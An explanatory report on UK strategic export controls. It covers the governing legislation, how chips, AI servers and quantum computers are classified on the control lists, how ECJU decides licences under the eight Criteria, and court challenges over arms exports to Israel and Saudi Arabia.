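# The legal framework of UK strategic export controls

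## The legislation and the bodies that apply it

Strategic export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. The United Kingdom applies them to military equipment and to dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. Many dual-use items are ordinary industrial products, and HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives aluminium alloys, bearings, lasers, machine tools and computers as examples. The controls are meant to keep British exports from contributing to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), destabilising build-ups of conventional arms, internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war. They also implement British commitments under agreements such as the Arms Trade Treaty.

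Three pieces of legislation make up most of the framework. The Export Control Act 2002 (the 2002 Act) gives ministers the power to impose controls. The Export Control Order 2008 (the 2008 Order), made under that power, prohibits particular activities unless they are licensed. Regulation 428/2009, which Britain inherited from the European Union, contains the main list of dual-use items. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which draws on three government departments, runs the licensing system. In 2025 it received 14,849 applications for standard individual export licences alone.

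### The activities that need a licence

Under the 2008 Order, an export takes place when goods leave the United Kingdom for anywhere other than the Isle of Man. The definition does not depend on a sale, so a company that lends a prototype to its foreign subsidiary still exports it. A ship or aircraft that leaves under its own power also counts as an export, even if it is only carrying passengers.

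"Technology" in the 2008 Order means information that someone could use to develop, produce or use goods, including blueprints, manuals and software. Sending it by email or fax, or describing it over the telephone, is a transfer by electronic means. A memory stick that holds technology counts as goods, so carrying it abroad is an export. Both exports and transfers of listed military technology need a licence. Face-to-face explanation falls outside these basic prohibitions and is controlled chiefly where it might assist a WMD programme.

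Technical assistance is help with repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing, use or maintenance, provided as a service. The government's guidance, *UK strategic export controls*, also includes training, consulting and passing on working knowledge in this category. Brokering means arranging deals in which goods move between other people, often between two foreign countries without entering the UK. An agent who brings a buyer and a seller together may therefore need a licence even if they don't own the goods or sign the sales contract.

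### The 2002 Act

Before the Export Control Act 2002, ministers controlled exports under the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939. Parliament meant the 1939 Act as a temporary wartime measure, but a 1990 amendment allowed it to continue without the emergency that had justified it. The Department of Trade and Industry's explanatory notes to the 2002 Act trace its replacement to Sir Richard Scott's inquiry into exports of defence equipment and dual-use goods to Iraq and the related prosecutions. Scott, who reported in February 1996, criticised the lack of parliamentary scrutiny of orders under the 1939 Act and the absence of any stated purpose for export controls. The *First Report* of the Quadripartite Committee, the MPs who then monitored arms exports, quotes his description of a government with "unfettered power to impose whatever export controls it wishes".

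A White Paper followed in 1998 and a draft Bill in 2001. The minister Nigel Griffiths told MPs that the final Bill addressed Scott's key recommendations and added powers over arms brokering and the electronic transfer of sensitive technology (*HC Deb 21 March 2002 vol 382 c452W*). The Act received royal assent on 24 July 2002 and came into force on 1 May 2004.

The 2002 Act authorises the Secretary of State to make orders controlling four kinds of activity, but does not itself prohibit any export. The four are the export of goods, the transfer of technology, the provision of technical assistance overseas, and trade in goods, which includes brokering. Ministers may regulate technical assistance and trade only in ways that correspond to, or connect with, a control on exports or transfers. They cannot, for example, create a brokering offence for goods that anyone may freely export. Some of the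 powers apply to conduct abroad, but only by a "United Kingdom person" (broadly, a British national or a body incorporated in the United Kingdom) or by someone acting under such a person's control.

Section 5 was the response to Scott's complaint about purpose. Ministers may impose a control to carry out an international obligation. Otherwise the item must belong to a category in the Act's Schedule. Military equipment and military technology qualify automatically. Cultural objects aside, anything else qualifies only if its export or use could have one of the harmful consequences in a statutory table:

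- damage to the national security of the United Kingdom or a friendly state, or to the security of their armed forces
- damage to peace, security or stability in any region or country
- the development, production or use of WMD
- breaches of international law or human rights, including internal repression
- terrorism or serious crime

These limits are fairly loose. An indirect consequence is enough, and the item need only be capable of causing it, so the Act can cover commercial machine tools and computer chips. Section 6 also exempts any order that expires within twelve months from the purpose test, although such an order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Ministers can also amend the Schedule, but only with the approval of both Houses. Unlike under the 1939 law, a minister who wants to go beyond the stated purposes for long has to win a vote.

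Section 8 protects three freedoms: communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research, making information generally available to the public, and communicating information that is already generally available. A control order may interfere with these freedoms only to the extent necessary. The weak point is that the Secretary of State both makes the order and decides whether it passes this test. The preamble to the 2008 Order addresses the test in one sentence, in which the Secretary of State records having considered the reasons for the controls and the freedoms affected, and having found the regulation necessary.

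A more useful exemption for researchers covers basic scientific research, meaning work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim. A university engineer working towards a product therefore cannot rely on it. The government's guidance on *Export controls applying to academic research* limits the exemption to dual-use technology. It does not cover technology on the military list, or cases where the end use, recipient or destination raises concern.

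Section 9 requires the Secretary of State to publish guidance on the general principles of licensing and lay it before Parliament, and officials must have regard to it when they decide applications. The guidance must address sustainable development and the harmful consequences in the statutory table. The current version is the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria of December 2021. Section 10 requires an annual report to Parliament. The report for 2025, which the House of Commons ordered to be printed on 15 July 2026, has a joint foreword by the business, foreign and defence secretaries.

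### The 2008 Order and its amendment

The 2008 Order came into force on 6 April 2009. According to an archived government guide to the Export Control Act 2002, it merged the separate orders that ministers had first made under the Act. The Order prohibits certain activities but allows the Secretary of State to permit them by written licence. Article 3, for instance, prohibits exporting military goods or transferring military software or technology electronically, subject to exceptions elsewhere in the Order. Other articles create the criminal offences, for which the 2002 Act caps prison sentences at ten years.

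Schedule 1 lists the military items subject to the strictest brokering controls. Schedule 2 is the UK Military List. Schedule 3 lists the dual-use items that the UK controls on its own initiative, with the prohibited destinations for each, and Schedule 4 names countries subject to embargoes or stricter controls. The prohibition on exporting Schedule 3 items, in Article 4, also covers shipments through a third country if the exporter knows that the goods will end up in a prohibited destination and that nobody will process or work on them along the way.

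Most dual-use entries are in Annex I to Regulation 428/2009 rather than the 2008 Order. They come largely from the multilateral regimes, informal groups of states such as the Wassenaar Arrangement that agree common control lists. The government compiles all these entries into one consolidated list for exporters, but only the underlying schedules and annexes have legal force.

Ministers therefore usually have to amend two texts at once. In a typical case, the Secretary of State made the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025 on 28 April 2025 under both the 2002 Act and Article 15(1) of Regulation 428/2009, laid them before Parliament the next day, and brought them into force on 20 May. They followed the "negative" procedure, under which regulations stand without Parliament's approval unless either House votes to annul them, and can take effect before the time for objection ends. The UK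 Parliament's timetable, *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025*, shows the procedure for the second set of 2025 regulations ending on 12 January 2026, almost four weeks after they took effect on 16 December. This formally meets Scott's demand for scrutiny, but while Parliament can block regulations, it has little power to shape them.

The most recent amending regulations are the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026. Ministers laid them before Parliament on 3 November 2026, with a planned start date of 1 December, according to *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), an Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) notice republished by the compliance website Mr. Sanctions. The regulations amend the military and dual-use lists, the country lists in Schedule 4 and the treatment of one general export authorisation.

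### Two dual-use regulations after Brexit

While the United Kingdom belonged to the EU, Regulation 428/2009 applied directly, without an Act of Parliament to bring it into British law. If it had lapsed after Brexit, the main dual-use list and the duty to obtain a licence for the items on it would have lapsed too. To avoid such gaps, Parliament kept directly applicable EU law as it stood when the post-Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, and let ministers correct the parts that no longer made sense. Ministers used that power to amend Regulation 428/2009 and substitute a new Article 15, under which they now update its list.

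The result is the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. "Assimilated" is the current legal label for EU law that Britain kept in this way. The earlier label, "retained", still appears in some commentary, including the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*.

The EU then replaced its own version with Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU Dual-Use Regulation. This regulation dates from 20 May 2021, almost five months after the cut-off, so it was never part of the law that Britain kept and does not apply in Great Britain.

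Northern Ireland follows a different rule because of its land border with the Republic of Ireland. To avoid checks there, the Brexit withdrawal agreement included a Protocol, later revised as the Windsor Framework, that keeps many EU laws on goods in force in Northern Ireland. Regulation 428/2009 was one of these laws. The Protocol treats a reference to an EU law as a reference to whatever replaces it, so when the EU adopted Regulation 2021/821, that regulation replaced 428/2009 in Northern Ireland. The 2008 Order can mislead readers on this point, because the text in force in April 2022 still defined Northern Ireland's dual-use regulation as 428/2009 "as it has effect by virtue of the Protocol", whereas the guidance in *UK strategic export controls* explicitly names Regulation 2021/821.

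Suppose a manufacturer sells a dual-use laser to a customer in Seoul. The exporter checks it against Annex I to the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation if it leaves from Bristol, or Annex I to the EU Dual-Use Regulation if it leaves from Belfast. Schedule 3 to the 2008 Order is relevant in both cases, and both exporters apply to ECJU. The two annexes draw on the same multilateral lists, so the answer will often be the same, but the ready-made permissions differ. The Bristol firm may be able to use a new open general licence, a standing permission for any exporter who registers and meets its conditions, which ECJU announced in June 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* explains that this licence extended open licence coverage to South Korea. The EU equivalents are the Union General Export Authorisations, for which HM Government counted 43 registrations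 in 2025, compared with 270 for the assimilated versions.

The rules for Bristol and Belfast differ much more if the customer is in Lyon instead. The laser needs a licence if it leaves from Bristol, even if only an open general one, because it is going to a foreign country. The EU Dual-Use Regulation treats a shipment from Belfast as a movement within the EU, which needs a licence only for the most sensitive items. This difference does not apply to a laser on the UK Military List, because the 2008 Order governs military exports from both places.

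The rules in the two cities can also differ because of timing. The European Commission's 2025 update to the EU list is dated 8 September, while the corresponding British changes took effect on 16 December. ECJU's advance notice, *NTE 2025/29* (2025), listed alignment with recent EU changes as one of their purposes, so the government is evidently trying to keep the lists close. To do so, it has to amend its own list each time the Commission updates the EU list. The Commission did so again in September 2026, adding chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

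### Who decides, advises and enforces

The 2002 Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. In practice the business and trade secretary exercises them, and is responsible for the content of the controls and for decisions to grant, refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. Departments work together on those decisions in the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which has no separate legal power to overrule the minister. ECJU's *About us* page describes the foreign and defence departments as the principal advisers.

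The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office advises on matters such as international obligations, repression and regional peace. The Ministry of Defence considers whether an export could endanger British or allied forces. The two departments jointly lead on the risk that goods will reach someone other than the stated user. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive communications and computer technology, and the energy department advises on chemical and nuclear matters.

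The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026. Jonathan Reynolds became its secretary of state on 20 July, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026), and the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July, confirmed the new name. The annual report went to print a week earlier and uses the old name. The department's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), on proposed amendments to the controls, appeared under the new name on 23 October. The licensing powers did not need rewriting because the Act refers only to the Secretary of State.

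HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, enforces the controls and works with Border Force to prevent, detect and investigate breaches. HMRC does not advise on licence applications or decide whether to prosecute after a criminal investigation. The Crown Prosecution Service makes that decision in England and Wales, and separate prosecuting authorities make it in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

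The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee and its Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls question ministers about export controls. In September 2025, three ministers from the trade, defence and foreign departments gave evidence to the committee on arms exports to Israel. The committee can press for explanations and better data, but it cannot vote on individual licences.

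## How the control lists classify chips and computers

An exporter first has to classify the product, which means finding out whether it is on one of the control lists. Classification depends on what the product is and what it can do. A chip fast enough to be listed needs a licence even if the foreign buyer is a hospital.

### The consolidated list and the regimes behind it

The December 2025 edition of the consolidated list, the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), reproduces the controls in force on 16 December 2025, apart from sanctions on particular countries. Its parts come from the following legislation:

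| Part of the consolidated list | Legal source |
|---|---|
| UK Military List | Schedule 2 to the 2008 Order |
| UK Dual-Use List | Schedule 3 to the 2008 Order |
| UK Security and Human Rights List | Articles 4A and 42S of the 2008 Order |
| Non-military Firearms List | Annex I to assimilated Regulation 258/2012 |
| Human Rights List | Annexes II, III and IV to assimilated Regulation 2019/125 |
| UK Radioactive Source List | Schedule to the Export of Radioactive Sources (Control) Order 2006 |
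| Dual-Use List | Annexes I and IV to the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation |

As with the dual-use regulation, the EU versions of the firearms and human rights regulations apply in Northern Ireland.

Annex I to the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation lists most controlled chips and computers. An exporter should also check the Military List, which covers electronics specially designed for military use.

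Annex I draws on four multilateral regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, including many of the electronics and computers on the list. Other entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. A regime's decision does not bind a British exporter until ministers write it into the law. Code letters beside each entry show its source, such as W for Wassenaar.

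### How to read an entry number

The entry for advanced chips is 3A501.a.16. The 3 stands for Category 3, electronics, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). Computers are in Category 4. The capital letter gives the type of item:

- A for equipment and components
- B for test, inspection and production equipment
- C for materials
- D for software
- E for technology

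A chip is therefore in 3A, the machine that makes it in 3B, and the information needed to design it in 3E.

The next digit usually shows where the control came from. In Category 3, numbers in the 000s come from Wassenaar, the 100s from the missile regime and the 200s from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 500s hold controls that states adopted outside the regimes, which have no regime letter. The code letters are a better guide than the digit because some entries have more than one source. For example, 4A001, which covers computers built for extreme conditions, comes from Wassenaar but also has a missile-regime mark. The last part of the number identifies the paragraph. In 3A501.a.16, "a" is the group of general-purpose integrated circuits and "16" is the paragraph on advanced chips.

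### What the older entries measure

Entry 3A001 covers electronic components, including chips hardened against radiation or rated for extreme temperatures, and the criteria depend on the component. For example, it covers some electro-optic modulators, which use an electrical signal to alter a beam of light. A modulator that operates at 20 gigahertz or more is listed if it loses no more than about half the light (3 decibels) and needs only a low voltage, such as less than 3.3 volts when measured at 1 gigahertz or below.

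Entry 4A003 covers digital computers whose Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraFLOPS, where one teraFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second. To calculate APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications by a weight, then adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The limit for information on how to develop or produce computers is 24 weighted teraFLOPS.

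An exporter counts processors together only if the processors share memory through hardware. The exporter does not add up machines joined by an ordinary network, so a data centre full of modest servers does not count as one very fast computer.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) suits traditional scientific computing, which needs precise 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and APP excludes those calculations. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero however fast it is, so a control on AI chips needed a different measure.

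### From national controls to the 500 series

Britain first controlled these technologies on its own initiative. Ministers made the *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* on 7 March 2024, effective 1 April. ECJU announced three new entries, PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015, on 12 March. *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls* (2025), by the trade consultancy Strong & Herd, lists their subjects as quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and advanced materials. The "PL" prefix marks a national entry in Schedule 3 to the 2008 Order.

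The 2024 text on advanced chips included a test based on a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. This rate measures how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one task. It is a poor guide to how fast each chip computes, and a manufacturer could slow the connections without reducing the computing power. Ministers revised the control in May 2025 to target chips suited to AI training, and the December 2025 text has no transfer-rate test.

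On 16 December 2025 ministers deleted all three PL entries and moved their contents into Annex I as 500-series entries. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) matches the old numbers with the new ones. The main entries for chips and computers are:

| Entry since December 2025 | Subject | Earlier entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Advanced chips | PL9013.a.4 |
| 4A507 | Computers containing advanced chips | PL9014.a.2 |
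| 4A506 | Quantum computers | PL9014.a.1 |
| 3B501.k and 3B501.l | Etching equipment; masks for extreme ultraviolet light | PL9013.a.2 and PL9013.a.7 |
| 3B501.a.4, f, m and n | Equipment for growing crystal layers, lithography and deposition; protective films for masks | None |
| 3E505 | Technology for the newest type of transistor | PL9013.d.2 |

The change aligned Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where the EU's own 500-series entries had applied since 15 November 2025. It did more than renumber existing entries, because most of the chipmaking equipment in 3B501 had no PL equivalent.

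These controls exist outside the regimes because regime members could not agree on them. Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. The EU's 2025 list includes controls that EU member states endorsed but regime members could not agree on unanimously (University of Liège, 2025). It was the first annual EU update to include such items, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

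The regimes still function. Their members agreed further changes in the 2025 reviews, and both the EU and Britain set out to adopt them in 2026. The 500 series therefore adds to the regime lists rather than replacing them. It restricts suppliers only in the states that adopt it, so a buyer may be able to find the same equipment elsewhere.

### The threshold for advanced chips

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any integrated circuit with one or more digital processing units and a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

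TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in training and running neural networks. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, and the 2 in the formula follows that convention. An exporter can therefore normally multiply the speed on the data sheet, in TOPS or teraFLOPS, by the bit length.

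Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in size, the larger one counts. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The threshold is 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (750 × 8 = 6,000) and 375 trillion at 16 bits.

Three further rules prevent exporters from choosing a conveniently low figure. They must use the highest speed the manufacturer gives in a manual or brochure. If the chip works at several bit lengths, they must use the one that gives the highest TPP, and if it has several processing units, they must add the units' figures together. Another rule works in the exporter's favour, because many chips run faster on "sparse" data by skipping zeros, but only the slower "dense" speed counts.

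The official note to the entry contains an arithmetic error. It gives a chip that performs 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits as an example of one that reaches the British threshold of 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800. The United States used a threshold of 4,800 in its October 2023 rules, so the drafters may have adapted an American example and changed the total but not the speed. Under the formula, a chip that scores 4,800 is below the British threshold, but an exporter whose chip scores between 4,800 and 6,000 would still be wise to ask ECJU.

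### Chipmaking equipment, transistor technology and quantum computers

Lithography machines, or scanners, project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Both 3B001, the Wassenaar entry, and 3B501 set a limit of 45 nanometres or less for the smallest feature a machine can print. This size is estimated by multiplying the wavelength of the machine's light by a constant, K, and dividing by the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens can gather. K is 0.35 in 3B001 but 0.25 in 3B501, which gives a smaller result for the same machine, so 3B501 can cover machines that 3B001 does not.

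A scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35 meets the feature-size test in 3B501 but not the one in 3B001. Its smallest feature under 3B001 is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, while under 3B501 it is about 36 nanometres. At this wavelength, the aperture must be at least 1.07 to bring the 3B501 result down to 45 nanometres. Only immersion scanners, which have a layer of liquid between the lens and the wafer, can reach that value. A scanner that meets the 3B501 test is on the list if it can also align successive patterns to within 1.5 nanometres.

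Other paragraphs of 3B501 cover etching machines, which remove material from the wafer, and deposition machines, which add thin layers of metals such as tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium. The etching paragraph includes equipment that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Manufacturers need that selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side.

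Entry 3E505 covers the technology for developing or producing chips with these transistors. It has no speed threshold, so it can apply even to slow chips. It includes "process recipes", the settings for a particular manufacturing step, but excludes tool maintenance.

Entry 4A506 classifies quantum computers by their error rate and their number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. It uses both measures because a machine with many unreliable qubits may be no more useful than one with fewer reliable ones. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits is controlled only if its average error in a standard two-qubit operation is 0.01 per cent or less. This threshold rises in steps to 0.6 per cent for machines with 1,100 to 1,999 qubits, and machines with 2,000 or more are controlled whatever their error rate. Quantum annealers, which solve a narrower range of problems, are exempt.

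### The changes due on 1 December 2026

All these thresholds come from the December 2025 list, and the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 may have changed some of them. The Regulations update Annex I for semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, according to the ECJU notice in Mr. Sanctions' *November 11, 2026* (2026). The notice gives no entry numbers or thresholds, so an exporter should check the 6,000 figure against the amended Annex I before relying on it.

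The EU's latest update suggests what the British changes might cover. The EU published it on 19 November 2026 as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, according to *Check your material master* by the software company AEB. It adds advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks and cleaning single wafers, The Brussels Times reported. Both updates draw on the regimes' 2025 reviews, but the British text need not match the EU's.

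### Classifying an AI server

Suppose a company in Bristol wants to export a server with eight AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. The data sheet lists a speed of 1,000 teraFLOPS per accelerator at 16 bits, but according to a footnote, this figure assumes sparse data. Each accelerator's speed on dense data is 500 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, 1,000 at 8 bits and 3 at 64 bits.

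Each accelerator has a TPP of 500 × 16 = 8,000, and the 8-bit figure gives the same result. Since this exceeds 6,000, an accelerator falls under 3A501.a.16 if the exporter ships it separately. The complete server falls under 4A507, which covers any computer containing at least one such chip.

If the dense speed were 350 teraFLOPS, the TPP would be 5,600 and neither entry would apply, even though the eight accelerators together would total 44,800. The formula adds up the processing units on one chip, not across all the chips in a server. A buyer could therefore assemble a large amount of computing power from chips just below the threshold without 4A507 applying.

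The exporter also has to check 4A003. If the accelerators count as vector processors and share memory, the server's APP is 8 × 3 × 0.9 = 21.6, far below 70. With 10 teraFLOPS per accelerator at 64 bits, the APP would be 72, and the server would fall under both entries. Equipment for linking several servers may be controlled separately under 4A003.g if each link carries more than 2 gigabytes per second. Category 5 can also apply because of networking and encryption functions.

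The design files need separate classification. Files for developing or producing the accelerator fall under 3E001, and also under 3E505 if the chip uses gate-all-around transistors. Files for the server fall under 4E001, which also covers technology for using it, such as installation and repair information. These entries cover only "required" technology, the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. The layout of the circuit board that connects the accelerators might qualify, but a drawing of the server's metal case probably would not.

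The software controls are narrower. Entry 4D001 covers programs specially designed to develop or produce the server, but not programs that merely run on it, such as drivers or AI training tools. The general entry for chip-design software, 3D001, leaves out 3A501.a.16. Software for designing advanced chips is controlled mainly under 3D006, which covers software specially designed for gate-all-around chips.

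### Published information and basic research

Under the General Technology Note in Annex I, information about a listed chip needs no licence if it is in the public domain, meaning that it is available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. A professor can therefore send a published article on gate-all-around transistors to a colleague abroad, but needs a licence to send a manufacturer's confidential process recipe. A similar note exempts public-domain software, including much open-source code.

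The same note also exempts basic scientific research, which could include a study of how electrons move through a new material. Neither exemption covers goods, so a university that posts a listed chip to a research partner abroad needs a licence even if the partner will use it only for basic research.

### Model weights and remote access

Neither Category 4 nor the software and technology entries of Category 3 mention AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A model might still fall under an entry because of its purpose. Entry 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed to generate "intrusion software", so it could include a model built for that task. That wording is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Even if it did apply, the public-domain exemption would probably cover the model's weights if its developer had published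 them without restrictions.

These entries do not mention remote access to computing power either. If a British company keeps its server in Manchester and rents time on it to a customer abroad, no hardware leaves the country, so 4A507 does not require a licence for the rental. The company would need one if it also sent the customer listed software or technology.

In November 2026, the United States addressed this kind of access by restricting exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The restriction still applies to the export of hardware to the data centre, not to each customer's remote session.

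## How a licence application is decided

For some goods and destinations, an exporter can register to use an existing licence and ship almost at once. For others, officials from several departments examine the buyer and the intended use, which can take weeks or months.

### The main types of licence

| Licence | Who can use it | What it covers | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard individual export licence | One exporter | A set quantity of specified items for a named recipient | Two years, or one for a temporary export |
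| Open individual export licence | One exporter | Repeated shipments of specified items to specified destinations | Five years |
| Open general export licence | Any exporter who registers and meets the conditions | Items and destinations listed in the published licence | Until the government revokes it |

Brokers use similar trade control licences for deals between foreign countries, and transhipment licences cover goods that only pass through the UK.

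The government publishes an open general licence only if it judges the exports consistent with the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, the eight tests it also applies to individual applications. Officials therefore assess the destinations once, before publishing the licence, and leave the exporter to check each customer. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*, an exporter who cannot meet the licence's conditions must apply for an individual licence.

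Applicants for an open individual licence name the items and destinations, but can sometimes supply the quantities and end users later. In 2025, ECJU issued 247 of these licences and rejected 44 applications. Rejected applicants have no formal right of appeal, because they can still apply for a standard individual licence for the same goods.

### From submission to decision

An exporter applies for a standard individual licence online. In 2025, 87 per cent of these applications went through LITE, the system that is replacing SPIRE. The exporter states who will use the goods and for what purpose, and supplies enough technical detail for ECJU's specialists to classify them.

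Staff in the business department sort the applications, and a licensing intelligence team makes additional checks. The Technical Assessment Unit then checks the classification. Many applications end there because the goods turn out not to need a licence, as in 2,865 of the 15,010 decisions (19%) on standard individual export licences in 2025. According to the UK government's index of notices to exporters, ECJU temporarily paused its separate classification service in October 2026. The proportion may therefore rise, because exporters who are unsure about a product now have more reason to apply for a licence.

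If the goods need a licence, the licensing unit consults the advisory departments. The Foreign Office may draw on its embassies, non-governmental organisations and credible press reports. The Ministry of Defence consults security and intelligence specialists, and the people responsible for protecting the armed forces' capability. Officials can return an application to the exporter with questions at any point. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss the case before the business department decides.

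Ministers may also revoke an issued licence if conditions in the destination change or new sanctions take effect, or suspend it if they might later restore it. They revoked four standard individual licences in 2025.

### The eight Criteria

The current Criteria date from 8 December 2021. Some require ministers to refuse a licence if they make a particular finding, while others only list factors that ministers must consider.

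Under **Criterion 1**, ministers must refuse a licence that would be inconsistent with the UK's international obligations and commitments, including those under United Nations sanctions, the Arms Trade Treaty, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the multilateral export control regimes. They cannot weigh the inconsistency against the benefits of the sale.

**Criterion 2** covers human rights and international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Ministers must refuse a licence if they find a clear risk that someone might use the items for internal repression or a serious violation of humanitarian law, or to facilitate either. They need not conclude that the items will be used this way. Internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention and disappearances, and evidence that the buyer has used similar items for repression counts against the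 application. If United Nations or Council of Europe bodies have established serious human rights violations in a country, ministers must show "special caution", but need not refuse every licence.

**Criteria 3 and 4** cover peace and security, inside the destination country and more widely. Officials weigh how the items could contribute to peace against how they could undermine it. Ministers must refuse a licence only if there is a clear risk that the items would undermine it "overall". Air defence equipment for a country under attack could pass this test even though the country's army would use it in a war. Criterion 2 does not require officials to weigh benefits against risks in this way.

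**Criterion 5** concerns the national security of the UK and its allies. Ministers consider whether someone could use the items against British or allied forces, and whether the export would expose classified information or capabilities. The criterion sets no level of risk at which they must refuse a licence.

**Criterion 6** concerns the buyer country's behaviour. Under paragraph (a), ministers must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that someone could use the items in an offence under international agreements on terrorism or organised crime. Under paragraph (b), they take into account the country's record on matters such as arms control and the non-use of force, but need not refuse because of it.

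**Criterion 7** concerns the risk that goods will be diverted to an undesirable user or purpose. The factors include the strength of the destination's export controls, its technical ability to use the items, and the risks of re-export and reverse engineering. The test also covers misuse by the declared end user.

Under **Criterion 8**, ministers consider whether the purchase would seriously undermine the recipient country's economy or hamper its sustainable development. They compare the country's military spending with its social spending, and consider its debt and the aid it receives.

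Ministers can still refuse a licence under Criteria 5, 7 and 8, although no particular finding requires them to. In exceptional circumstances, they can also refuse for a reason outside the eight criteria if the export could seriously damage Britain's international relations.

### The 2021 revision and the force of the guidance

The 2021 Criteria replaced a version from March 2014 that incorporated the EU's common rules on arms exports. The old Criterion 2 required refusal if there was a clear risk, whereas the new one requires it if the government "determines" that there is. The old Criterion 3 ruled out items that would provoke or prolong armed conflict, and the old Criterion 4 required refusal if there was a clear risk that the recipient would use the items aggressively against another country. The government now weighs both considerations as part of an overall assessment.

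Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, argued that the revision gave ministers more discretion and made their decisions harder to challenge. The government presented the revision as an update following Brexit. The critics' case is strongest on Criteria 3 and 4, where ministers can now weigh a benefit to security against a danger that previously required refusal. Adding the word "determines" probably made less difference, because courts already left the assessment of risk largely to ministers. Some changes made the tests stricter. Criterion 2 now covers items that "facilitate" a violation as well as those used to commit one, and the refusal test in Criterion 6(a) is new.

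The Criteria are guidance under section 9 of the 2002 Act, so they have less force than legislation. Ministers may depart from them for a good reason, but a court can intervene if ministers ignore or misunderstand them.

### The F-35 litigation

The dispute over F-35 fighter parts for Israel tested how far ministers could depart from the Criteria. In September 2024 the government found a clear risk under Criterion 2 that Israeli forces might use certain items to breach humanitarian law in Gaza, and it suspended the licences for those items. It exempted F-35 parts unless they were going directly to Israel. British companies supply components for the whole F-35 programme, which has its own open general licence. The parts enter a shared pool that serves every country flying the aircraft, including Israel.

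Ministers accepted that some of these parts might reach Israeli aircraft and contribute to serious violations. Criterion 2 would normally have required them to stop the exports. They departed from it because the defence secretary had advised that they could not withhold parts from Israel alone without disrupting the entire F-35 fleet, and that this would harm international peace and security.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to rule the exception unlawful. It argued, among other things, that ministers had misunderstood Britain's duties under the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. The court rejected the claim on 30 June 2025. It would not decide whether Britain had breached treaty duties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. It also held that the government, which answers to Parliament and the electorate,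 should decide whether to withdraw from a defence programme that ministers reasonably considered vital. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal.

Campaigners had more success in 2019, when the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. Ministers had not tried to assess whether past strikes by the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law. The court did not order an end to the sales, and ministers resumed licensing in 2020 after carrying out the assessment. The High Court dismissed a second challenge in 2023. Claimants therefore have a better chance of showing that ministers left out a necessary step than that they reached the wrong conclusion.

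### Refusals and appeals in 2025

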